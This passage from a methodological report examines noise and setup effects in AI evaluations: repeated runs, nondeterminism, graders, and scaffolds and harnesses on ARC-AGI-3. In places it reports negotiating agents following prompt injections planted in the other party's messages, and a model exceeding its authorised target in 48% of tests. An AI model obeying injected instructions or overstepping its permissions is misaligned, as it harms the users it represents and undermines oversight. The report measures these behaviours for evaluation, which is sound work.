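Error bars also omit the effect of any choice that the evaluator never varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Messing's work covers variation from sources such as the prompt and the judge model. If the grader wrongly rejects the same 20 correct solutions in every run, the example agent's score will be 4 points too low however many runs the evaluator makes.

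## Experiments that repeat AI evaluations

The agent tested on 500 tasks in the worked examples comes from an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same evaluations ten times. Other researchers have repeated only one part of the process, such as the grading or the training of the model, to measure how much noise it adds.

### Ten runs of 500 programming tasks

Each task asks an agent to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests decide whether it has succeeded. The group tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training on programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model from Mistral. Each model worked in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one that the group wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The group tested each pairing of model and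 scaffold at the temperature that the model's developers recommend or use, and again at temperature 0. This gave twelve configurations, and the group ran each one ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
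| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. If its developers had run it once, made a change that had no effect and run it again, they could have reported an improvement of 3.6 percentage points.

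These gaps between the best and worst runs are about what the standard deviations imply. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores are on average 3.1 standard deviations apart, which is 2.2 points for the agent whose scores varied least and 5.5 for the one whose scores varied most. The gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure for comparing studies.

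Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread of scores for any agent. The spread was larger for four of the six, although ten runs are too few to be sure that the increase is real. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose that setting to get a repeatable score would have tested a much weaker agent without removing the variation.

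In 11 of the 12 combinations, the ten scores were consistent with a normal distribution. There was no sign of the split that Nagel saw in Dallas, where a few runs jammed and the rest did not. But a total over 500 tasks can look smooth while single tasks swing between success and failure. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, it would therefore always fail 47.1% of the tasks, always solve 15.5%, and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so results were mixed on 27.1% of the tasks. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case. That figure is actually the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5, and the full gap is wider.)

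The more relevant figure depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can test each attempt and try again gets a success rate close to pass@5. If nobody checks the output, pass^5 is a better guide to how reliable the agent is.

A high pass@1 does not guarantee consistency. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had the highest pass@1 (63.5%) of the six agents at the usual temperature, but its pass^5 was 14.4 points lower.

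### How one word leads to a different strategy

A language model bases each new token on all the text so far, so once two runs differ by one token, the probabilities of every later token differ too. In an agent's run, the difference can also lead to a different tool call, which gives the model other information to reason from.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 diverged when asked to change a component called Paginator in Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class. It then searched a single file and found the right one, but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other run continued with a plan to check the Django source code. It then searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

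Runs usually separate very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature. Temperature 0 delayed it to token 56, but both positions are within about the first 1% of the text.

The Django example shows how a small difference can grow, but it cannot show that those few words decided the outcome, since each run had many later chances to go right or wrong. Most differences in wording do not change the outcome. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet on 73% of the tasks five attempts would all end the same way. The group expects longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to accumulate, which is plausible, but their experiment did not compare short tasks with long ones.

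### Why a fixed seed does not fix the output

Traffic simulators are built to repeat exactly. When a SUMO user got slightly different results on Windows and Linux, Jakob (2022) treated this as a fault and asked for the smallest set of steps that would reproduce it, in a reply on the simulator's mailing list titled *different results under Linux and Windows*. With a language model on a shared server, such differences are normal, even if the evaluator fixes the seed.

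The seed controls the random draws that pick each token, but not the probabilities, which come from a very long series of additions and multiplications. A computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the result. If it keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

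The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), consider this the main reason nearly all language model services give varying output. They reject the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual computation rarely includes a step where that order matters. An evaluation score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

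Hardware also affects results, because the software chooses different calculation routines for different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The model always picked the most likely token, so there were no random draws. According to a summary of the results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), accuracy in BF16 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9% between setups, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so 9% is about three answers.

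Such tiny rounding errors can change which token is most likely when the top two are almost tied. Where the answers diverged, the probabilities of the top two tokens differed by a fraction of a percentage point. Yuan and colleagues found much less divergence in a 32-bit format, which rounds more finely.

### What exact repetition costs

Developers can now make a model's output repeatable, at some cost in speed. Cooper and colleagues describe the main methods, including their own, ReproFuse:

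| Method | How it works | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines (He and Thinking Machines Lab) | Same order of additions for every batch size | One type of GPU | Matrix multiplication about 20% slower |
| LLM-42 | Generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation and redoes it where they differ | One type of GPU | Falls only on requests that need repeatable output |
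| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 | Several types of GPU, but under 3.4% of problems still diverge | The chip reads twice as much data for each token |
| ReproFuse | Fixes the order of additions on every GPU | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

In seven test calculations, ReproFuse gave exactly the same numbers on all three types of GPU. LayerCast's numbers differed between GPU types in all seven, although its differences are usually too small to change a token. But ReproFuse covers only the layers that do most of the arithmetic, and the group tested it only on single GPUs with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

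An outside evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers cannot install any of these methods. The methods also don't remove variation caused by tools that respond at different speeds. Even a perfectly repeatable evaluation shows only one of the possible results, like a traffic simulation that always uses the same seed.

Differences in output sometimes have a much simpler cause, such as the date. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the change of date altered the output for up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a difference between GPUs. They fixed the date for their reported experiments.

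### Repeating only one part

When an evaluation is rerun in full, both the agent and the grader contribute noise to the results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the grader's share. The benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent reads images and uses simulated phone apps, and a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. Ma, Feng and colleagues ran two agents three times from start to finish, then had the grader mark a fixed set of transcripts three times.

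With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for full runs and 0.95 for grading alone. With Kimi 2.6, it was 0.70 for full runs and 0.79 for grading alone. The Kimi figures cannot both be accurate, because a full run includes the grader's noise as well as the agent's. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 5. Still, the results suggest that the grader contributes a substantial part of the noise, and repeating the grading is much cheaper than repeating the agent's work.

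Ma and colleagues conclude that the noise is small and does not affect the ranking of models. That is convincing for large gaps, such as the 7 points between Claude 4.5 Opus, which came first, and GPT-5.4, but less so for small ones, such as Claude 4.5 Opus's lead of 0.7 points, or about two scenarios, over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system of four AI agents that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent ranks the possible diseases, and the other three then comment on the ranking without changing it. Chen removed these three one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. This was in effect a placebo test, because the removals should not have affected the share of patients with the correct disease in first place. That share nevertheless changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. The ranking agent ran at temperature 0.3 and sampled new outputs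 in every rerun.

Removing the agent that writes the summary caused the largest change and seemed to improve the diagnoses, with a p-value of 0.063. Chen made six such comparisons. If they were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about a third of the time by chance alone. A researcher who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded from this result that writing summaries did harm.

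Results for individual patients are less stable than the overall score. In one comparison, 57 patients switched between a correct and an incorrect first diagnosis, but the score moved by only 1.8 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Applied to 57 disagreements, the two-run method from the statistics section suggests that two runs of the same system should typically differ by 1.2 points, so a change of 1.8 is unremarkable.

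Training also adds noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained existing models further to reason in Greek. For several weeks they tried to improve disappointing test scores with new training data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets the starting values of the new parameters and the order of the training data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had seen between datasets or training methods.

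Two of these runs scored about the same and the third scored far lower, so the average of 73.8 describes none of them, as with the freeway that jams on some simulated mornings. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It also did much worse on logic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one training run in three may fail like this, but one failure in three runs is very weak evidence for that rate.

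Training noise matters for claims about a method, such as whether a new dataset improves a model. It matters less for judging how good a released model is, because every user gets the product of the same training run. Outside evaluators usually can't measure training noise, since only the developer can retrain the model.

### Safety measures can vary more than headline scores

When an evaluation is repeated, a safety result can vary even if the overall score is stable. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests AI agents that negotiate for a person, for example over a refund or a medical bill. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without exceeding its authority, accepting terms worse than the person's limit or revealing private information. In some scenarios, the other party's message contains an injected instruction, such as a fake security check that requires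 a passport number. Injection compliance is the share of these scenarios in which the agent follows the instruction.

Liu ran 1,435 scenarios with each of 17 models and repeated the whole test with two further seeds for two of them:

| Model | Faithful success, three runs | Injection compliance, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 54%, 54%, 56% | 19%, 19%, 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30%, 30%, 29% | 57%, 46%, 47% |

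One reason for the difference is that only 205 scenarios, one in seven, contained an injected instruction. With 205 independent scenarios, chance gives each run a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, and three runs would typically span up to about 6 points. The 11-point span for Qwen3.5-9B is on the high side, but three runs are too few to tell whether anything besides chance contributed.

Qwen3.5-9B had the highest injection compliance of all 17 models based on its first run, but it would have ranked third based on either of the other two. The choice of run also affects how well the defences seem to work. Liu tested a software guard that blocks unauthorised agreements and reported compliance of 35% with it, compared with 57% without. Against the three-run average of 50%, the reduction is 15 points instead of 22. A checklist of the agent's duties reduced compliance to 20%, well below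 all three runs without it. However, each defence had only one run, so its figure is uncertain too.

Repeat runs also show whether an attacker could succeed by trying again. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in a single run. If it has a 5% chance of complying with each request every time, somebody who sends the same request 20 times has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead always complies with the same 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, trying again gains nothing. Pass@1 is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who runs each request once cannot tell them apart.

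### How many runs to make

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect a difference between two agents. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference, each agent needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their experiment:

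| True difference | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. With a single run of each, the true difference would have to be about 6 points to be detected.

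These counts treat the standard deviation as known. An evaluator who has to estimate it from two or three overall scores needs more runs than the table gives, but can avoid much of the problem by using the results on individual tasks. The counts also apply only to differences on these 500 tasks, because more runs do not reduce item variance.

The US federal formula for traffic simulations would require eight runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, given an average of 34.4%, a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a tolerance of 5% of the average. But that tolerance is 1.7 points, which is larger than many of the improvements AI developers want to detect.

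The GPU time needed rises quickly as the differences get smaller. The 80 runs of Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 hours each. Comparing two such agents with 36 runs each would take about 3,150 GPU hours.

Repeating the training costs far more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a similar formula to calculate that, for a 90% chance of detection, they would need to train about 11 models per method to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither, so they turned to measures that seeds barely affected, such as the language of the model's reasoning, which was Greek in all three training runs, including the one with the low score.

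## Comparisons between AI evaluation setups

Ten runs of one agent on 500 programming tasks usually score within a few points of each other, but moving the same model to another scaffold can change its score by almost 30 points. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks over ten runs in nano-agent and 34.9% over ten runs in R2E-Gym. The standard deviation between runs in each scaffold was 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the gap between the two averages is almost 50 times its standard error. More runs in R2E-Gym alone would not have shown an evaluator that the model could solve nearly two-thirds of the tasks in another scaffold.

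The AI counterpart of a second simulator is therefore a second setup that differs from the first in at least one layer, such as the scaffold or the grader.

### One model in two scaffolds

If R2E-Gym were simply the worse scaffold, every model would score lower in it. But Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher there than in nano-agent, and DeepSWE-preview 3.0 points higher. Only Devstral-2 lost, so what matters is how well a particular model and scaffold suit each other. The choice of scaffold then also changes the answers to questions about which model is better:

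| Difference in tasks solved | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 minus DeepSWE-preview, usual temperature | 32.1 points | 0.5 points |
| DeepSWE-preview minus Qwen3-32B, usual temperature | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview minus Qwen3-32B, temperature 0 | 4.0 | −3.1 |

At the usual temperatures, the three models rank in the same order under both scaffolds, which is all the relational standard for simulators requires. However, Devstral-2's half-point lead in R2E-Gym is smaller than its standard error, so the result there is effectively a tie. At temperature 0, the order of the two smaller models reverses. The reversal is too large to attribute to the random draws, since both differences are at least four times their standard errors.

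The bottom two rows also show how much DeepSWE-preview's extra training improved its performance over Qwen3-32B's. If DeepSWE-preview's developers had tested it at temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, the scaffold they trained it in, they would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

Bjarnason's group set out to measure run-to-run variance, not to explain the gap between the scaffolds. The serving software is an unlikely cause, because Devstral-2 ran on Mistral's own servers with both scaffolds. A mismatch in how the model writes its tool calls is more plausible, but checking this would require reading the failed attempts.

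A difference in results is easier to trace if only one layer changes. Ma and colleagues built their phone-app benchmark with two ways for the model to use tools. In one, the model writes Python code, which suits tasks with loops and conditions. In the other, it fills in structured tool calls, which are clumsier for such tasks but less prone to formatting errors. Both use the same scenarios and apps, so an evaluator can switch between them without rebuilding the benchmark. The group also made smaller collections of 276, 165 and 30 tools, down from 511, to test whether a long list confuses the model.

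### The harness that discarded the model's reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize calls all the software around the model a "harness", although the part that controls what the model remembers between moves is strictly speaking a scaffold.

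In May 2026, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and published their reading of the models' reasoning as *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games ARC Prize withholds and 13.3% on the public ones. Its attempts at first gave OpenAI staff the same impression ARC Prize had, of a model that dwelt on each move and made little progress.

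OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the harness, the software that ran the model. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves either.

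OpenAI replaced both with settings from its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. But it is plausible that the new settings caused the improvement, since any player who forgets the plan after every move will play badly. ARC Prize later measured a larger effect with a newer model.

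A third setup raised the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores on the public games are:

| Setup | How the model keeps track of the game | Score |
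|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest dropped | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its own earlier reasoning, summarised when long | 38.3% |
| Schema | A program of the game's rules, tested against past moves | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated. Zeng's group reran every game that scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the higher score. Suppose a game is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on any run. Its true average is 75, but under this rule it averages 82.5, even if the extra reasoning has no effect. Still, rerunning low-scoring games cannot explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%. ARC Prize has not verified the Schema results.

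### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both sets of results in September 2026 as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran six levels of reasoning effort in each:

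| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

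Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so extra spending cannot explain the higher scores.

The two columns of scores support different conclusions about whether more reasoning helps. The best and worst reasoning levels are 45 points apart in the Standard harness but 3 points apart with the adapter, partly because there is so little room above 96.7%. The dip at low effort in the Standard harness is odd. It may occur because a model with no private reasoning has to put its plans in its visible notes, which the harness keeps, whereas the harness discards the little private reasoning a model does at low effort. Chance can't be ruled out either, because ARC Prize gives one score per level and no spread between runs.

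The high score depended on both the adapter and a better model, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored only 38.3%, even though it was tested on public games that seem easier.

The gap between harnesses persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness.

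| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not name the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, because the standard score is much lower. Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other. All three models are within 2.5 points of each other with the adapter, and more than 31 points apart without it.

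The machines that run the model are also part of the setup. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, they changed results by up to 9%, much less than the scaffold did for Devstral-2 or the adapter did for Astra.

### Same answers, different grades

Changing the grader takes little work because the evaluator can reuse the model's existing answers. Khoeurn and colleagues did this with their five-agent system for questions about Korean policy reports. They first measured a small lead in correctness, 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 2, using a grader that was given a record of the system's intermediate steps. When a grader received only the answers, the system trailed by 0.010. When a different language model wrote the answers, it trailed by 0.118.

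Despite the change of sign, the figures are compatible with no difference under any of the three conditions, because the uncertainty intervals include zero. The regrading also changed which sources the grader could see and which server it ran on. The lead in completeness is more convincing because it appeared both in the answer-only grader's scores and in ratings of one run by people who didn't know which system had written which answer.

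In a cleaner comparison, Khoeurn's group kept the answers identical and removed only the part of the record in which one agent checks the finished answer, and some grades changed. Including another model's verdict can apparently change the grades a model gives, so two teams that use the same grading model may still disagree if they show it different material.

They also describe a study by Akarsu and colleagues of five systems that answer questions from documents. The researchers kept the systems fixed and varied the documents, the grader and the software that represents text for searching. When they changed where in the process they measured citations, the ranking of the systems reversed.

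Two graders are more informative if they work in different ways. In the phone-app benchmark by Ma and colleagues, one grader compares the final contents of the simulated apps with the expected changes, and another is a language model that reads the whole conversation. If an agent adds the wrong item to a shopping cart and then describes its purchase persuasively, the language model might accept it. A second language model could easily make the same mistake, but the comparison of the cart's contents will reveal the error.

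### Who publishes which score

ARC Prize and OpenAI had the same results for GPT-6 Astra but presented them differently. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% among the model's headline results. ARC Prize reported it beside the 62.7% and promised to label both conditions on its leaderboard from then on.

Its summary table is less careful, listing 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, although the first score comes from the official harness and the second from the adapter. Subtracting one from the other gives a rise of 92 points in two months. Using GPT-6's 62.7% from the Standard harness instead gives a rise of 55 points, which is a fair comparison only if that harness did not change in the meantime.

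Comparing scores from different sets of games can cause similar confusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that appears to be for the unpublished ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.7 times as much on the public games as on the unpublished ones. If the same ratio applied to Opus 5, it would have scored about 52% on the public games, well above OpenAI's model. The ratio may well differ between models, but these two scores aren't enough to tell which model was ahead.

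ARC Prize's own test of Astra is stronger evidence than a developer's announcement, because ARC Prize ran the model itself on games it does not publish. But the test was not fully independent, because the context features came from OpenAI. The Decoder also reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, noted in response to OpenAI's earlier results that the two organisations had discussed at length how best to test OpenAI's models. Like the developers of CityFlow, who checked their simulator against SUMO, the two organisations had reason to resolve some disagreements in advance. Doing so helps to get the settings right but makes later agreement less informative.

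### One standard harness or several

A simple model of the scores makes the disagreement easier to follow. Write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ as

$$s_{m,h} = a_m + b_h + c_{m,h}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general ability, $b_h$ is how much the harness helps or hurts every model, and $c_{m,h}$ is how well this model suits this harness. If models A and B run in the same harness, their scores differ by

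$$s_{A,h} - s_{B,h} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{A,h} - c_{B,h})$$

The general effect $b_h$ has cancelled, but it does not cancel if each company picks its own harness. A company can then raise its score by building a better harness rather than a better model. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a consistent comparison between companies. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. The scores of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon support ARC Prize on one point, since the Standard harness still separates these models and the adapter barely does.

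But the term for how well model and harness suit each other remains, and it can be large. Moving from nano-agent to R2E-Gym changed the three models' scores by 7.5, 3.0 and −28.6 points. If the harness affected all models equally, these changes would be about the same. The adapter's gains on ARC-AGI-3 also differ, at 16.5, 29.7 and 47.7 points, but they are weaker evidence because a model that starts at 81% cannot gain 30 points. As a share of the points each model was missing without the adapter, the gains are similar, at 88%, 100% and 95%.

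Using the same harness does not guarantee equal treatment, either. According to The Decoder, a dispute in July concerned whether ARC Prize had accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, an identical harness could still have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

The best argument for using several harnesses is that a fault in one looks like a weakness of the model. ARC Prize published a detailed reading of 160 attempts, and OpenAI's own staff initially drew the wrong conclusion from the attempts they examined. But it took a second setup to show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play came from lost memory. OpenAI mentions an earlier case in which a public benchmark gave surprisingly low scores because its generic harness also dropped the model's reasoning.

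OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should rely on tests that use its recommended settings. This suits OpenAI, but it also makes sense for customers who will use those settings. When somebody is choosing between companies, however, $b_h$ again fails to cancel. Chollet acknowledges this as "a potential parity issue" but thinks it tolerable if evaluators clearly report settings and cost. He rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, and allows general settings available to every user of the company's service.

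### Getting the most out of a model

On a third view, a gap between harnesses is a finding about the model, because the better setup has revealed an ability that the other one missed. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. The argument is that a model can fail a game for many reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a deleted plan, but is unlikely to solve dozens of unfamiliar games by accident.

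The adapter contains no information about the games, costs less to run, and lets Astra keep only what it has worked out for itself. The extra 37 points are therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can do. This makes the 62.7% a poor estimate of its ability at such games, though a fair estimate of how well it plays when it has to rely on its own notes.

Schema's results are harder to credit to the model alone, because Schema prescribes a method. With that method, two Claude models reached 99% between them and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The models may already have been capable of inventing such a method, but this cannot be determined from the scores because the harness supplied it. ARC Prize's trial of Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, provides better evidence of what a model can devise itself. Astra could run code in a sandbox, and in a maze game it wrote its own maze solver and later added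 rules for guards and patrols. ARC Prize still treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

Elicitation can also be expensive. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that a program from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers scored 54% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $30 a task. The best commercial model without such a program, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The two used different models, so the comparison does not isolate what the program added, but the price matters when judging whether ordinary users will get the higher score.

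Reporting the best score from many setups also biases the result upward. If ten setups were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would be 2.3 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by running the winning setup again and reporting only the new result.

Which score matters depends on the decision. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, the best result a determined user could achieve is more relevant than the score in a standard harness, because that user will not keep to the harness. An evaluator who relied on the official score of 13.3% would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability at the public games.

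Tests of how an agent behaves need the same care. OpenAI's launch announcement describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI measured the 48% without the safeguards used in its products. The figure is useful for judging the model itself, or what could happen if the safeguards failed, but it does not measure how often the product a customer uses would exceed its permissions.

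## Where AI evaluation differs from traffic simulation

A traffic simulation imitates a road, whereas an AI evaluation usually runs the system itself or something close to it, such as the model OpenAI tested without its product's safeguards. This makes some transport modelling methods easier to apply to AI evaluation and others harder.

### What the randomness stands for

Nagel put randomness into the Dallas simulations because real traffic has it. The spread between seeds is therefore a prediction about real traffic, and it can be wrong. In the Vissim runs described earlier, changing only the seed produced less than half the variation in peak-hour volumes that permanent counters recorded.

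A language model samples tokens in an evaluation the same way it does when somebody uses the product, so the evaluator doesn't have to check whether the randomness is realistic, as a traffic modeller does. If an agent solves a task in 70 of 100 runs, a user with the same task and settings has about a 70% chance of success. The evaluator only has to match the product's settings, which rules out lowering the temperature to make the runs agree.

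Repeat runs can therefore be used in AI evaluation without modification, and their results are easier to interpret than in transport modelling. Averaging many runs makes the estimate more precise, but each user still gets a single run, so the variation between runs is part of how the product performs.

A new random seed in a traffic simulation also changes the simulated drivers, though, while a repeat run of a language model sends the same words again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one wording produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and another once in 100, a thousand runs of the first will probably produce no harmful answers. To get the equivalent of new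 drivers, an evaluator has to vary the requests as well as repeat them.

### Checking the result against real use

Engineers calibrate a traffic model against traffic observed on particular days, and they can count vehicles without using the simulator. Most AI evaluations have no such independent record to compare against. A coding benchmark measures whether an agent passes its tests, but not how well it works for the people who later use it.

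Researchers can get closest to the transport method when they use language models to simulate people, because the random draws then represent human variation again. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum from the website Voat, with a language model controlling each user. They set the activity levels from ten 30-day periods of real data, then ran the simulation 30 times and compared it with a separate set of 30 real periods. The table gives averages with 99% confidence intervals.

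| | 30 simulated months | 30 real months |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 (595–625) | 591 (505–677) |
| New threads | 593 (577–610) | 569 (495–642) |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 733 (601–865) |
| Average toxicity score | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) |

The simulation roughly matched the real number of users and threads but produced 23% more comments. As with Vissim, the runs varied much less than real periods did. Both columns are based on 30 periods, so the interval widths can be compared directly, and the real interval for users is almost six times as wide. That implies a coefficient of variation of about 5% between simulated months and 29% between real ones.

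A simulation may match the real totals but still get the details wrong. In the median real month, the most active 1% of users started 30% of the threads, compared with 5% in the simulation. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones. These two errors partly cancel out in the average toxicity score.

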